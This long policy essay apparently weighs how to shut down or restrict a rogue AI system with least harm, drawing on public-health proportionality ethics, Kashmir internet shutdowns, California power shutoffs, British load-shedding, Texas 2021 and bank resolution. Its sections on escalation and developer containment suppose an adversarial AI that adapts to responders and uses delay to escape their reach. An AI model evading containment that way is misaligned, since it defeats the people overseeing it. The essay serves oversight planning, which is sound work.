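Officials judge whether a measure is proportionate by comparing its harm with the harm it prevents, and whether it is the least restrictive means by comparing it with other measures. Withdrawing the hospital model at midnight could be proportionate if it killed four people and saved a thousand, but still be wrong because suspending one customer's account would have saved the same thousand. Closing a data center might be the only way, and therefore the least restrictive way, to stop an agent that defaces websites, but it would be grossly disproportionate if it also cut hospitals off from their records.

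The terms are confusing because different texts organize them differently. The Siracusa Principles, in the version published by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, require a "necessary" limitation to be proportionate and state the rule about less restrictive means separately. Childress and colleagues list proportionality, necessity and least infringement as three conditions. Allen and Selgelid argue that necessity and least infringement are logically equivalent, because a harm is necessary only if no equally effective alternative would cause less harm.

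Responders need to rank the particular actions open to them, rather than choose the mildest kind of measure first and then the mildest degree of that kind. Allen and Selgelid reject this two-step approach with the example of a 1,000,000% tax on sugary drinks, which is a tax in name but works as a ban. A tax that falls only on poor districts might also be worse than a ban that treats everyone equally. Similarly, a responder who assumes that blocking a network is always milder than cutting power could block a whole country's traffic to avoid unplugging one rack of machines.

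### Three measures and three answers

The alarm in the earlier worked example had a 20% chance of being true, and a real incident would kill 1,000 people, so on average 200 people would die if nobody acted. Suppose responders can now choose among three measures, again with invented figures.

| Measure | Share of deaths averted | Expected deaths from the rogue system | Deaths from the measure | Total expected deaths |
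|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0% | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Narrow | 60% | 80 | 2 | 82 |
| Regional | 90% | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Full shutdown | 99% | 2 | 400 | 402 |

An official who insists on at least 95% effectiveness has to choose the full shutdown, because no other measure is that effective. That makes it the least restrictive means of achieving the official's aim, even though twice as many people would die as if nobody had acted. An official who wants the least burdensome measure that helps would choose the narrow shutdown, and one who wants the fewest total deaths would choose the regional one.

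All three could claim to be following the principle, or at least its spirit, but they define the aim differently. If the aim is to stop the system with near certainty, almost no mild measure can achieve it, and officials can justify nearly any harm as unavoidable. A separate proportionality test would rule out the full shutdown here, because the shutdown does more harm than it prevents.

Minimizing total deaths may still not be the right standard. Compared with doing nothing, the regional measure saves 4.5 people for each one it kills, which is better than Gordon-Solmon and Pummer's illustrative three to one. But compared with the narrow measure, it saves only 60 more people and kills 38 more, a ratio of about 1.6 to one. Someone who gives special weight to the patients' right not to be killed would probably choose the narrow measure, even though 22 more people would die on average. An adviser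 who compares each measure only with doing nothing would hide this choice.

The ranking also changes with the evidence. If the alarm had less than about a 13% chance of being true, the narrow measure would have the lowest total as well. The full shutdown would do better than the regional one only if more than 4,000 people were expected to die without action.

### Must the milder measure work equally well?

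Allen and Selgelid interpret the principle in Childress and colleagues as applying only to choices between equally effective measures, and they consider it self-evidently correct in those cases if everything else is equal. But no two measures in the table are equally effective, so the principle, read this way, cannot rule out any of them. An official would have to choose among them on other grounds.

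In a dispute about trans fats, David Resnik argued that a ban might be unnecessary, since education and labels might work as well. James Wilson and Angus Dawson replied that he had ignored the people who would probably die while officials waited to see whether those measures worked. They thought necessity required the best balance of benefits and drawbacks. Allen and Selgelid agree that those deaths matter but call them "foregone benefits", which are not part of the necessity condition as Childress and colleagues wrote it.

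They also show that the option with the best ratio of benefit to burden may not bring the most benefit. Suppose an education campaign brings 10 units of benefit for 1 of burden, and a quarantine brings 20 for 10. Education has a much better ratio but only half the benefit. In the containment example, the narrow measure saves 60 people for each one it kills, far more than the regional measure does, but it leaves 80 expected deaths. A responder who looked only at ratios would almost never choose a broad measure, however many people were in danger.

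In 2001, Nancy Kass suggested a compromise under which officials should reduce a program's burdens as long as doing so does not greatly reduce its effectiveness. On this view, responders should clearly prefer the regional measure to the full shutdown, because expected deaths from the rogue system would rise by 18 while expected deaths from the response would fall by 360. It is less clear whether they should give up another 30 percentage points of effectiveness for the narrow measure, because Kass does not say how much loss is too great.

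Judges have split over the same issue. The Supreme Court of India's *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India* (2020) contrasts two approaches. German courts ask whether a less restrictive alternative would be equally effective. A milder measure is usually at least slightly less effective, so most policies pass this stage, and the outcome usually depends on a later one, when judges weigh the policy's benefit against its burden. In the Canadian approach, as the Indian judges understood it, the government must restrict rights as little as possible, even if the alternative is less effective, so it risks losing whenever someone can think of a slightly milder policy.

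The judges drew on a middle course proposed by the legal scholar David Bilchitz. Officials would list the feasible alternatives and keep those that achieve the aim "in a real and substantial manner". They would then estimate how each affects people's rights and choose the best overall, considering both effectiveness and burden. In the example, this approach would rule out doing nothing but probably keep the narrow measure. The official who wanted 95% effectiveness would also have to explain why 90% was not enough.

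Bilchitz's approach is the most useful for containment, because officials have to compare measures that differ in both respects. The objection that it turns the principle into another form of proportionality is partly right, since both involve weighing benefits against burdens. But officials who have to list alternatives may find one that nobody had considered, which is unlikely if they only ask whether the benefits of a single proposed shutdown outweigh its burdens.

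Allen and Selgelid would go further and drop the pass-or-fail conditions. They suggest judging how acceptable a measure is by how effective, proportionate, mild and publicly justified it is, so that strength in one respect could make up for weakness in another. Such a scale could also reflect how confident officials are in their estimates. But an official under pressure could excuse almost any measure by finding something good about it. Fixed conditions are cruder, but an outsider can more easily tell when someone has broken them.

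Officials should also consider combinations of measures. Allen and Selgelid point out that if the principle allowed only one measure for each broad goal, it could stop a government from both quarantining people and supplying medicine, even though each does a different job. Responders might likewise suspend one customer's account and warn the companies under attack to close their networks. If the two steps together averted 80% of the deaths but caused five others, the total would be 45 deaths, lower than for any single measure in the table.

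### Who has to prove that a milder measure would fail?

Under UN ECOSOC's text, the state must justify limiting a right. Childress and colleagues similarly put the burden of proof on whoever proposes force, but they require only a good-faith belief supported by reasons. Officials often don't have to try the milder measure first. Allen and Selgelid doubt that the burden belongs on only one side. Delay also causes deaths, so anyone who claims that education would work as well as a ban should have to provide some evidence.

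A practical reason to put most of the burden on the responders in an AI incident is that the developer or the government will have the logs, the list of accounts and the test results, while a hospital about to lose its service will have none of them. The hospital can reasonably demand an explanation of which narrower measures the developer considered and why it rejected them, but not proof that those measures would fail, because nobody could supply that proof in time.

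### What counts as a burden?

Real measures are harder to compare than the three above, where only deaths were counted, because they also interrupt work, education and companionship. Responders must decide how much each loss matters. Byskov (2019), in *Qualitative and quantitative interpretations of the least restrictive means*, distinguishes two ways of doing this. On the quantitative view, the least restrictive measure is the one that leaves people the most options. On the qualitative view, which he defends, it is the one that best protects the freedoms people have most reason to value. For example, he argues that the freedom to care for one's children matters more than the freedom to choose between two equally good brands of washing liquid.

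He criticizes the "intervention ladder" from Britain's Nuffield Council on Bioethics, which ranks policies from doing nothing up to eliminating choice. Ranking containment measures by how many accounts they interrupt would have the same weakness. Suspending a chatbot for ten million people who can switch to another one would rank as far more restrictive than disconnecting twelve hospitals.

Byskov also points out that the same measure burdens some people more than others. Isolation is a greater restriction for a disabled person who relies on relatives for care, unless someone arranges other care. Yan Cheng was in that position in Hubei. So a substitute can change which measure is the least restrictive. If the twelve hospitals have an older model ready, withdrawing the current one everywhere might burden people less than closing the data center that holds their records. Without a fallback,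 closing the data center could be the less restrictive measure.

The obvious objection to any least-restrictive rule is that doing nothing restricts people least. Dawson raises this objection to the Nuffield ladder, arguing that doing nothing in an epidemic would be irresponsible. Defenders can reply that the rule applies only when other things are equal, after officials have considered effectiveness and fairness. Byskov accepts this reply but thinks defenders who make it give up the quantitative view, because they then put other concerns ahead of the number of options.

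His own view requires someone to decide which freedoms matter. He expects a short list, including health care, food and shelter, to apply to everyone, and further items to depend on people's circumstances. Someone who has to decide quickly could use the short list. The further items are harder to use because a developer cannot reliably tell which users would be devastated to lose an AI companion. The number of accounts is a poor measure of harm, but the developer can count them quickly.

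### When starting small is dangerous

Taken literally, the principle might suggest trying the mildest measure first and escalating only when it fails. Gruetzemacher recommends planned escalation against an adversarial system because such a system adapts to the response. But a system that can adapt might also use the time responders spend on mild measures to get out of their reach. Gruetzemacher also notes that some incidents may unfold faster than people can make decisions, which would leave no time to escalate in steps.

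Suppose each percentage in the table is the chance that the measure stops the rogue system completely, and that the regional measure would work whenever the narrow one would. Suppose also that responders try the narrow measure first, see at once whether it has worked, and take the regional one only if the attack continues. The alarm is false four times out of five, and in those cases they kill two people instead of 40. If the alarm is true and the narrow measure fails, the regional one still has a 75% chance of working. Total expected deaths are about 25, compared with 60 if responders begin with the regional measure.

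That calculation suits an accidental fault. If an adversarial system used the delay to escape the reach of the regional measure, trying the narrow measure first would lead to about 85 expected deaths. Trying it first reduces expected deaths only if the regional measure has more than a 32% chance of still working after the narrow one fails. These figures exclude anyone the system would kill while responders waited to see whether the narrow measure had worked, which could take hours.

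Responders should therefore start with the mildest measure that does not ruin the stronger ones' chances of working. Sometimes they can improve those chances by preparing the regional measure and warning hospitals before they suspend the first account. If they have good reason to think a narrow measure would only alert an adversary, going straight to the broader one can be consistent with the principle, because the narrow measure would not achieve the aim.

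An official who is unsure what kind of system is involved can always call it adversarial to justify skipping every mild step. This is dangerous because most alarms about rare events are false. Responders should have to point to evidence that this particular system is reacting to them, or explain why they could not wait to find out.

### Reversible measures, deadlines and review

Officials can limit the harm from a mistaken decision by choosing a measure they can undo. They can easily restore a suspended account or a blocked address, but not electronics destroyed by an electromagnetic pulse. When two measures would do about the same harm on average, the reversible one is better because responders can correct it as they learn more. They might begin with broad restrictions and then lift them one service at a time, much as Melbourne's officials reduced their cordon from nine buildings to one.

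But reconnecting a hospital cannot undo any deaths that occurred while it was disconnected. Starting with a broad stop is tolerable for billing or planned screening, where an hour's interruption does little damage, but much more dangerous for emergency care, where much of the harm may come in the first hours. A developer could therefore exempt emergency services from the first broad stop, unless the rogue system was running on the same machines.

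A time limit helps prevent an interruption from continuing long after the danger has passed because nobody remembered to end it. If an order expires unless someone renews it, anyone who wants to keep hospitals disconnected has to give a current reason. But a rogue system might still be active when the order expires, so officials could let the broad part of the order lapse automatically while keeping the suspected accounts suspended.

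Review adds a second judgment, preferably by someone who did not give the order. It helps only if the reviewer can see the evidence and acts before the harm is done. India has tried both time limits and review for internet shutdowns.

### Kashmir's internet

On August 4, 2019, the authorities in the Indian state of Jammu and Kashmir cut off mobile phones, landlines and the internet in the Kashmir valley. The next day, India's government ended the state's special constitutional status. Anuradha Bhasin, executive editor of the Kashmir Times, could not publish the paper's Srinagar edition and asked the Supreme Court to restore communications. Mukhopadhyay and Gupta (2020), in *Jammu & Kashmir Internet Restrictions Cases*, write that 12.5 million people were affected and that the internet shutdown was the longest in any democracy.

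The government said that messages on social media could incite violence. Opposing lawyers replied that it could have blocked only social media, as officials had done there in 2017. The government answered that selective blocking had failed then and was not technically possible. In its January 2020 judgment, the Supreme Court of India rejected this argument because accepting it would give the government "a free pass" to cut off the whole internet every time. The judges held that the state should at least have tried to find out whether a narrower block was feasible.

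Anthropic was in a similar position in June 2026, when it had no reliable way to check users' nationality and disconnected everyone. By the Indian court's reasoning, a developer should not be able to justify disconnecting hospitals merely because it never worked out how to separate them from its other customers. That reasoning would not help the hospitals once a shutdown has begun, when it is too late to build a way to separate them.

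The judges held that the area and duration of a restriction must match what is necessary, and that officials may use only the least restrictive measure. They did not settle how effective a milder alternative has to be. Under rules from 2017, a less senior official could order a telecommunications suspension when there was no time to consult a superior, but the order lapsed unless the superior confirmed it within 24 hours. A committee then had five working days to review it. Because the rules set no maximum duration, the judges prohibited indefinite suspensions and required a new review at least every seven working days. They also told officials to publish their orders.

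This structure makes sense for an AI shutdown, because someone can act at once and a more senior person soon has to take responsibility. But the later deadlines are far too slow for hospitals. Five working days can be a full week, and by then most emergency patients endangered by the shutdown would have recovered or died.

Despite these principles, the judges did not restore the internet. They ordered officials to review all the restrictions immediately and to "consider" allowing hospital services, limited online banking and government websites. They did not dismiss the state's warnings of danger, partly because it had not fully informed them about conditions there. The state had produced only sample orders, saying there were too many to hand over. It therefore benefited from its own failure to provide evidence, which defeats the purpose of making the state justify its restrictions. A court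 reviewing an AI shutdown could easily make the same mistake if the developer or the government kept its evidence secret.

Officials eased the restrictions after the judgment. On January 14, they allowed fixed-line connections for hospitals and other essential institutions in Kashmir that had installed firewalls, but only to approved websites. The list of approved sites grew from 329 at the end of January to 1,674 in late February, and on March 4 officials allowed access to all websites. Mobile users still had only 2G, an old and very slow standard. This gradual return suggests that selective access had been possible, but it does not prove that officials could have managed it the previous August.

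Then Covid arrived, and several groups asked the Supreme Court of India to restore 4G so that people could reach medical services and online classes. In *Foundation for Media Professionals v. Union Territory of Jammu and Kashmir* (2020), the court noted that the orders covered the whole territory without explaining why every district needed them. But it gave no immediate relief, citing terrorism, and referred the matter to a committee of three senior officials who worked for the governments defending the restrictions.

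It is unclear whether the cutoff saved lives. The government counted about 108 terrorist incidents, in which 30 civilians died, between August 2019 and late April 2020. The restrictions were in force throughout that period, so they may have failed, or the violence might have been worse without them. Human Rights Watch quotes India's foreign minister, who in 2022 dismissed the idea that cutting the internet could be more dangerous than losing lives, and a Kashmiri journalist who said the cutoff created "a fertile ground for rumors". Neither compared the region with similar places that stayed connected.

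### What happened to the safeguards

Officials across India have often ignored the ruling. Maheshwari and Daka (2024), in *Curtains over Connectivity*, report 428 internet shutdowns between 2020 and 2024 and find that most of the state governments responsible had not published their orders. In January 2024, Supreme Court judges told the government it must publish the review committee's decisions on Kashmir, according to Newslaundry's *SC tells govt to publish review panels orders on JK internet curbs* (2024). But the court turned down an application to enforce its guidelines on shutdowns, according to Scroll's *Supreme Court dismisses plea seeking enforcement of guidelines on internet shutdowns*.

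India's new national rules on internet shutdowns took effect in November 2024. They limit a shutdown to 15 days and to the smallest area necessary, and require officials to publish their reasons. SFLC.in's *Assessing legality of internet shutdown orders in India under the Telecom Act* examined orders from 2025 and 2026 and found that several states still cited the old rules. Officials in Assam cut off entire districts "until further orders". Most orders remained unpublished, so people often learned of a shutdown only when their connection failed, and had little chance of challenging it.

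India imposed 65 shutdowns in 2025, fewer than in previous years, according to Access Now's *One region, half the world’s shutdowns* (2026). The decline does not show that the ruling worked, since the number also depends on how much unrest there was.

States have complied better with one safeguard. SFLC.in found that most now specify how long a shutdown will last. Anyone can see whether an order has an end date, but judging whether it covers the smallest necessary area requires evidence that officials keep to themselves. Hospitals facing an AI shutdown would have the same difficulty, so they could hold a developer to a promise to restore service or renew its order within six hours much more easily than to a promise to use the least restrictive means.

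## How do other sectors switch off services people cannot live without?

Stopping a factory press makes it safe, but stopping a ventilator may kill the patient. Engineers therefore try to identify a system's safe state, the condition in which it does least harm when stopped, before anyone has to stop it. Electricity companies and bank regulators have a similar problem on a larger scale, because they sometimes have to interrupt services they know people depend on.

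### When "off" is not safe

In a fail-safe design, a fault or a loss of power puts the system into its safe state without anyone having to act. On many trains, air pressure holds the brakes off, so a burst hose stops the train. This works only where stopping is safe. An airliner's safe state is parked on the ground, and the crew need working controls to get it there, so designers make the controls fail-operational, meaning that they keep working after a fault. If one flight computer fails, others take over.

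A nuclear reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down. Control rods end the chain reaction within seconds, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat, at about 6% of full power just after shutdown and about 0.5% a day later. In a reactor that normally makes 3,000 megawatts of heat, that is about 180 megawatts at first and 15 the next day, enough to melt the fuel if nothing cools it. At Fukushima, Japan, in March 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically when an earthquake struck. A tsunami then knocked out most of the backup power for cooling, and three cores melted.

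Staff have to keep a patient breathing even if the ventilator stops. A battery gives them some time, an alarm alerts them, and they can squeeze a bag by hand in place of the machine until they find another.

Switching off a service can also protect some people while endangering others. Cutting the current to a power line keeps it from starting a wildfire, but someone the line supplies may rely on electric equipment to breathe.

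### California's planned power shutoffs

In strong winds, power lines can touch trees or fall onto dry ground and start fires. A line owned by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), California's largest utility, started the Camp Fire of November 2018, which killed 85 people. To prevent such fires, utilities sometimes cut the power before the wind arrives. They call this a Public Safety Power Shutoff.

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates the state's private utilities, first issued guidance on these shutoffs in 2012, according to its *Evolution of PSPS Guidelines*. A utility must show that a shutoff is necessary, according to CPUC's *Unofficial Compendium PSPS Guidelines and Rules* (2022). It may use one only as a last resort, after considering alternatives and weighing the danger of a fire against the harm of the outage. This is the comparison in the earlier formula,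 with the chance of a fire replacing the chance that an alarm is true. Within ten business days of restoring power, the utility must report how it reached its decision.

Under guidelines from May 2019, utilities were supposed to warn emergency agencies and critical facilities two to three days ahead where possible, and other customers one to two days ahead. PG&E now aims to alert customers 48 hours before a shutoff, 24 hours before, and just before the power goes off, but a sudden change in the weather can shorten the notice.

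The system performed badly in its first autumn under those guidelines. Utility Dive reports that the three largest private utilities cut off more than 2.1 million customer accounts in late 2019, and many accounts serve a whole household. Over three shutoffs that fall, PG&E failed to give advance notice to about 50,000 customers and to 1,100 on Medical Baseline, a program for people who need energy for medical reasons, according to CPUC (2021). Its website did not work for most of one shutoff, its outage maps were inaccurate, and emergency agencies could not get into the online portals meant to give them data.

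The utilities were also meant to justify a shutoff by weighing the dangers of an outage against the risk of fire. *Decision Addressing the Late 2019 Public Safety Power Shutoffs* (DeAngelis, 2021) found that all three had largely failed to do this, or even to identify the dangers, including obvious ones to schoolchildren and people on medical equipment. TURN, a consumer group, asked PG&E and San Diego Gas & Electric for their cost-benefit analyses and concluded that neither had done one. PG&E's reports gave the number of customers who would lose power, including medical customers, but did not estimate what would happen to them. DeAngelis concluded that the utilities may have cut power more often than necessary.

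The utilities' financial incentives may help explain this. PG&E had filed for bankruptcy in January 2019 because of the billions of dollars it expected to owe for wildfires. A utility could be exempt from liability for a shutoff if the CPUC found it reasonable, and the CPUC has no power to award damages for injuries or lost wages. A company that pays for fires but not for most of the harm from outages has a reason to cut the power too readily.

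In June 2021, the CPUC tried to correct this by barring utilities from raising rates to recover revenue lost during shutoffs until they improve how they weigh public harm (CPUC, 2021). But PG&E estimated its lost revenue at only $13.8 million for 2019 and $4.9 million for 2020, a tiny fraction of the cost of a major fire. A separate penalty for PG&E's failures in fall 2019 was larger, at $106 million, but refunds the company had already given customers counted for $86 million of it.

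Rules from 2021 also require utilities to rehearse a shutoff every year, provide places to charge medical devices, and survey people with disabilities and other needs about whether warnings reached them. Utilities must also share their lists of critical facilities with local governments that ask, according to CSAC's *CPUC Issues Decision on PSPS Mitigation for Utilities* (2021). CPUC staff still counted 4,272 missed notices in PG&E's shutoffs of 2022 and 2023, including some that PG&E should have sent afterward.

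Utilities can also fail to cut the power when they should. Millions of people in Southern California had no electricity in January 2025, many because of planned shutoffs, according to *Beneath the smoke*. But utilities did not shut off power for the Eaton Fire that month, which investigators suspect a utility's equipment started, or for the 2021 Dixie Fire, which PG&E's lines caused. *Co-exposure to planned power outages and wildfire PM2.5 and acute healthcare utilization* (Wilner, Jones-Ngo and colleagues, 2026) cites both fires as reasons to study how shutoffs and fires interact.

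### Do planned shutoffs make people ill?

Wilner and colleagues studied emergency visits and unplanned hospital admissions among California adults from 2013 to 2019. For each visit, they checked whether the patient's zip code had a shutoff that day and on the same weekday in other weeks of that month. Because this compared each patient only with themselves, lasting differences between people, such as smoking or poverty, could not explain the result.

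When a shutoff cut power to more than 593 customers in a zip code, the odds of a visit for breathing problems were 6% higher that day (95% confidence interval 2% to 11%). The odds were 29% higher (15% to 44%) for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease that some patients treat with oxygen at home. Visits for heart disease and psychiatric problems did not clearly change, and neither did visits after smaller shutoffs.

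Loss of power to oxygen equipment is a plausible explanation. The batteries in oxygen concentrators often last three to four hours, while the median shutoff lasted 86 hours. This might also explain why Wilner and colleagues found no link between a shutoff's length and the number of visits. Nearly all the shutoffs lasted more than eight hours, by which time many batteries would have been empty.

The total effect on hospitals was probably modest. The study includes 965 COPD visits on days with a shutoff of any size. If the 29% increase applied to all of them, shutoffs would account for about 220 visits in seven years. But these figures exclude people who died at home and people who stayed away from the hospital because of the outage. The study also did not estimate how many fires the shutoffs prevented. One fire as deadly as the Camp Fire could outweigh all these visits, so the results are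 not enough to show that the shutoffs did more harm than good. They are still a reason to supply batteries and improve warnings.

### Registers of people who need power

A utility can deliver a battery only if it knows who needs one. Medical Baseline gives people with certain conditions extra energy at the lowest rate, and utilities also use it as a list of customers who need special warnings. In July 2021 it covered 464,737 customers at four utilities, or 2.7% of their total, according to CPUC's *Resolution E-5169* (2021). A PG&E study found that two thirds of eligible customers did not know about the program. Customers who know about it but can easily afford their bills have little reason to apply, since the main attraction is a discount.

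Other registers have similar gaps. British utilities keep Priority Services Registers of customers who may need help when a service fails. For *Reducing health inequalities in disasters*, Logan, Rundblad and colleagues (2024) surveyed 5,148 UK adults. Of these, 297 said that losing powered medical equipment at home would significantly affect their health or that of someone they cared for, but only 31.6% of the 297 reported that anyone in their household was on a register. In a New York City survey, *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents*, the figure was 40% among households with someone who depended on powered equipment, though the group was small.

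Logan and colleagues found little sign that people stay off a register because they have made their own arrangements. Those without backup supplies or plans were generally no more likely to register than those with them. Only 23% of the people who needed power for medical equipment or refrigerated medicine had another source. Of those who would call themselves disabled, just 58% said they would be vulnerable in a disaster, so an invitation to register as "vulnerable" could miss the rest.

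Registers can miss people who need equipment only briefly. *Keeping the power on to home medical devices* points out that Australians who borrow a machine for two or three days may not bother to apply for the country's life-support list. PG&E has tried to find people missing from its register with a model that predicts which customers are likely to qualify for Medical Baseline. The model should help the company direct its advertising, but it cannot establish who will be on oxygen on the night of a shutoff.

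Logan and colleagues conclude that governments should rely less on lists and make their general emergency plans work for disabled people. The lists' low coverage supports this conclusion, since help that goes only to people on a list will miss most of those who need it. A partial list is still useful for deciding whom to telephone first, but it becomes dangerous when officials assume that anyone not on it can cope.

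### Britain's list of protected sites

When there is too little electricity for everyone, officials have to decide who keeps it. Britain's plan for this is the UK Government's *Electricity Supply Emergency Code* (2026). Network companies divide their customers into 18 blocks and cut them off in turn, usually for three hours at a time. Sites on a four-tier protected list keep their supply for as long as possible.

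| Tier | Why a site qualifies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Losing it would disrupt the energy system or worsen the shortage | Power stations, gas terminals and compressors |
| 1 | Lives would soon be at risk | Hospitals with emergency departments or intensive care |
| 2 | Public health, essential services or national security would suffer seriously for an unacceptably long time | Ambulance control rooms, water treatment, large care homes, data centers vital to essential services |
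| 3 | Repeated cuts would do very costly damage or take over 12 hours to recover from | Steel and glass works |

Organizations must apply for protection, and those in tiers 1 and 2 need a government department's support. Most must also show that they cannot manage with their own generators. Every two years the network company asks each site to confirm that it still qualifies, and can remove sites that do not reply. This removes businesses that have closed, but a hospital that fails to reply could also lose its protection.

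Households are never on the list, and National Grid's *Rota load disconnections* warns that people on a Priority Services Register lose power like everyone else. This is probably because a network company usually cannot supply one house without supplying the whole circuit. If every circuit with a vulnerable resident stayed on, there would be little left to cut. A large site can have its own cable, and the code generally requires either that or a connection that keeps very few neighbors supplied.

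The rotation gives these residents some protection instead. If engineers had to cut two blocks at a time, each block would lose power for three hours in every 27. Three hours is close to the limit of an oxygen concentrator's battery, and the code allows for delays of up to an hour in restoring some blocks during a severe shortage. Even so, residents can prepare for an outage of this length far more easily than for one of 86 hours.

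Protecting selected sites also takes time. NESO, the national grid operator, explained in a proposal to change the grid rules that the existing rules required cuts of 20% to 40% of demand too quickly for network companies to use the blocks. Critical sites would then have lost power even where sparing them was technically possible. A newer procedure lets the industry protect sites without waiting for emergency powers, but it needs at least eight hours' warning.

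### Texas, February 2021

Britain's top tier of protection covers the sites that keep the energy system running, ahead of hospitals. Texas had failed to protect many such sites when a severe winter storm arrived in February 2021. Power stations froze, and many gas-fired ones ran short of fuel. On February 15 the grid operator, ERCOT, began ordering blackouts to keep demand in line with supply and prevent an uncontrolled collapse that could have left the state without power for weeks.

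Those blackouts also cut electricity to some of the wells and processing plants that supplied gas to the power stations, so the stations could generate less electricity and the shortage got worse. According to *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021), by the federal energy regulator FERC, most of the gas production and processing facilities that investigators surveyed were not on the lists of critical customers or otherwise protected. Facilities had to apply for that status, and many companies had never filed the form.

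The missing entries made the crisis worse but did not start it. Of the gas-fired units that had fuel problems, 60% had already shut down, lost output or failed to start by February 14, the day before the large blackouts began. Gas facilities also lost power because the weather brought down lines, and their own equipment froze. FOX Weather's *Texas blackouts caused by frozen power generators, gas facilities* reports that investigators identified frozen equipment and failures at power plants as the primary cause. Nobody has established how many megawatts a complete list would have saved.

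FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021) reports that an average of 34,000 megawatts of generation, nearly half of ERCOT's record winter demand, was out of service for more than two days. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days, according to American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures*. The blackouts were supposed to rotate, as in Britain's plan, but the cuts were so deep that some local utilities had almost nothing left to switch off except circuits with hospitals and other critical customers. They could not restore one neighborhood by cutting another, so the same homes stayed without power.

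Texas's health department eventually counted 246 deaths from the storm, most of them from cold. BuzzFeed News estimated that about 700 more people than usual died that week, with a range of 426 to 978. As in other blackouts, the official count probably missed some deaths. Neither figure separates deaths caused by the power cuts from other deaths in the storm, or shows how many deaths better protection for gas facilities would have prevented.

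Texas had some warning. A cold spell in 2011 had also shut down power plants and gas facilities and led to blackouts, and the 2021 storm was the fourth in ten years to endanger the American grid, FERC reports. It was already known that gas and electricity depended on each other, but the lists operators used to decide which circuits to cut did not reflect this.

### Closing a bank over a weekend

When a bank fails, its customers may be unable to pay wages or buy food, whereas customers of an ordinary company can usually go elsewhere. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators in many countries therefore required large banks to plan for their own failure. Banks identify their critical functions, such as taking deposits and making payments, and arrange their companies, contracts and computer systems so that those functions can continue while the rest closes. Dealing with a failing bank in this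 way is called resolution, and authorities try to finish the urgent part between Friday evening and Monday morning.

Silicon Valley Bank UK, which served mostly technology and life sciences companies, needed resolution in March 2023, when its American parent was collapsing. The Bank of England's *Report under section 79A of the Banking Act 2009* (2024) shows that customers' deposits fell from about £9.6 billion on Thursday, March 9, to £6.7 billion on Friday. At 11 p.m. that Friday, the Bank of England announced that it intended to put the British bank into insolvency. Customers would then have been unable to make or receive payments, according to the law firm Freshfields, which advised the authorities.

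The Bank of England had announced that night that the British bank had no critical functions supporting the financial system. That may have been true, but it didn't account for how much individual customers relied on the bank. According to Freshfields, the authorities turned to other options over the weekend as they learned more about how many technology and life sciences companies banked there. The Bank of England later acknowledged in a report that many customers had a "critical dependency" on the British bank.

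At 7 a.m. on Monday, the Bank of England announced that HSBC had bought the failing bank for £1. Accounts and other services kept working. The American parent lost its shares and £355 million it held in instruments designed to absorb losses, but depositors lost nothing. The failing firm's owner therefore bore most of the loss, whereas customers bear much of it in California's shutoffs.

In 2022 regulators had made the British business a separate company with its own capital, which gave HSBC something to buy. But legal separation did not allow the company to run independently, because it still relied on its American parent's technology, including its payment systems. The Bank of England had to work with American officials to keep those systems available after the sale.

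The rescue also depended on luck. HSBC was the only credible bidder, and the government had to change banking rules to meet its conditions. Without a buyer, the authorities might have had to carry out the insolvency they had announced on Friday. The rescue is therefore good evidence that a fast transfer is possible, but only weak evidence that it would work when several large banks fail at once.

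### What each system knew about the people who depended on it

| System | What those in charge knew beforehand | What they missed |
|---|---|---|
| California's shutoffs | Which circuits they would cut, how many customers were on them, and who was on Medical Baseline | Many people eligible for Medical Baseline, and the likely harm even to those on it |
| Britain's Priority Services Registers | Which households had signed up | About two thirds of those with powered medical equipment |
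| Britain's protected sites | Each site's address, activity and tier | People who depend on equipment at home, because the list covers only organizations |
| Texas's critical customers | Which facilities had applied for protection | Most of the gas facilities surveyed |
| Bank resolution in Britain | Every customer's account and balance | How badly some companies would suffer without their bank |

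Most of these gaps come from using records for purposes other than their original ones. Medical Baseline began as help with energy bills, and the critical functions test was about financial stability. Voluntary registration adds to the problem, because people and companies that do not apply may be just as dependent as those that do.

In California, PG&E knew how many medical customers it was about to cut off but did not assess the danger to them, so better records would not have been enough. But in Texas, a more complete list could have changed which circuits operators cut, even if they had no time to think about each one.

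The sale to HSBC protected the British bank's customers even though the authorities had only begun to understand how much those customers relied on the bank. Every account stayed open, so nobody had to apply for an exemption or prove a need. A substitute that covers everyone is harder to arrange than a priority list, but it protects people whose dependence nobody has noticed.

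## How can an AI service be prepared so that stopping it does less harm?

To cover everyone, the twelve hospitals would need a second way to do triage and drug checks, ready before the developer stops the model at midnight. The hospitals and the developer would have to arrange this together, because the developer decides what to stop and when but does not know which of the model's answers affect a patient. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) recommends that developers and customers agree on backup systems in advance wherever an interruption could do significant harm, and that their contracts require it.

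### Restricting a model without stopping it

O'Brien and colleagues list full shutdown as one of five "deployment corrections" that a developer can make after releasing a model. The other four are restricting particular users, limiting how often people use the model, removing some of its abilities, and forbidding certain uses. In the hospital case, the developer could cut off every copy's access to tools and the web, which the agents need to break into other computers. The model could still read a nurse's notes and reply in text, so triage and drug checks might continue if the hospitals' own software supplied the patients' records.

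A developer can also keep an allowlist of customers who retain access when others lose it. In one hypothetical scenario, unknown people are using a model's agents to steal trade secrets. The developer limits requests from everyone except customers already on the list, such as emergency services and energy companies. It then contacts safety-critical customers not on the list to discuss other systems.

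An allowlist does not always work. In another of their scenarios, the developer withdraws its model from everyone because attackers could break into the exempt accounts. In a third, the model starts giving irrelevant answers and an automatic limit cuts off all but a few essential users. About 15% of those users' requests still get irrelevant answers until staff shut the model down a few hours later. A pharmacist would notice an irrelevant answer but might miss an error in an answer about the right drug. Exempting hospitals therefore makes sense only if the developer has some reason to think their copies are working properly.

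Developers can make these corrections only to models they still control, not to copies that people have downloaded. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) included the corrections in a broader defense plan, along with continuous monitoring and thresholds for when to use them. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) examined the US government's readiness, with loss of control as one of its three scenarios. In July 2025, Somani and colleagues reported that companies' safety frameworks had no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They advised developers to prepare rapid and flexible containment, agree on how staff should escalate an incident, and hold regular exercises.

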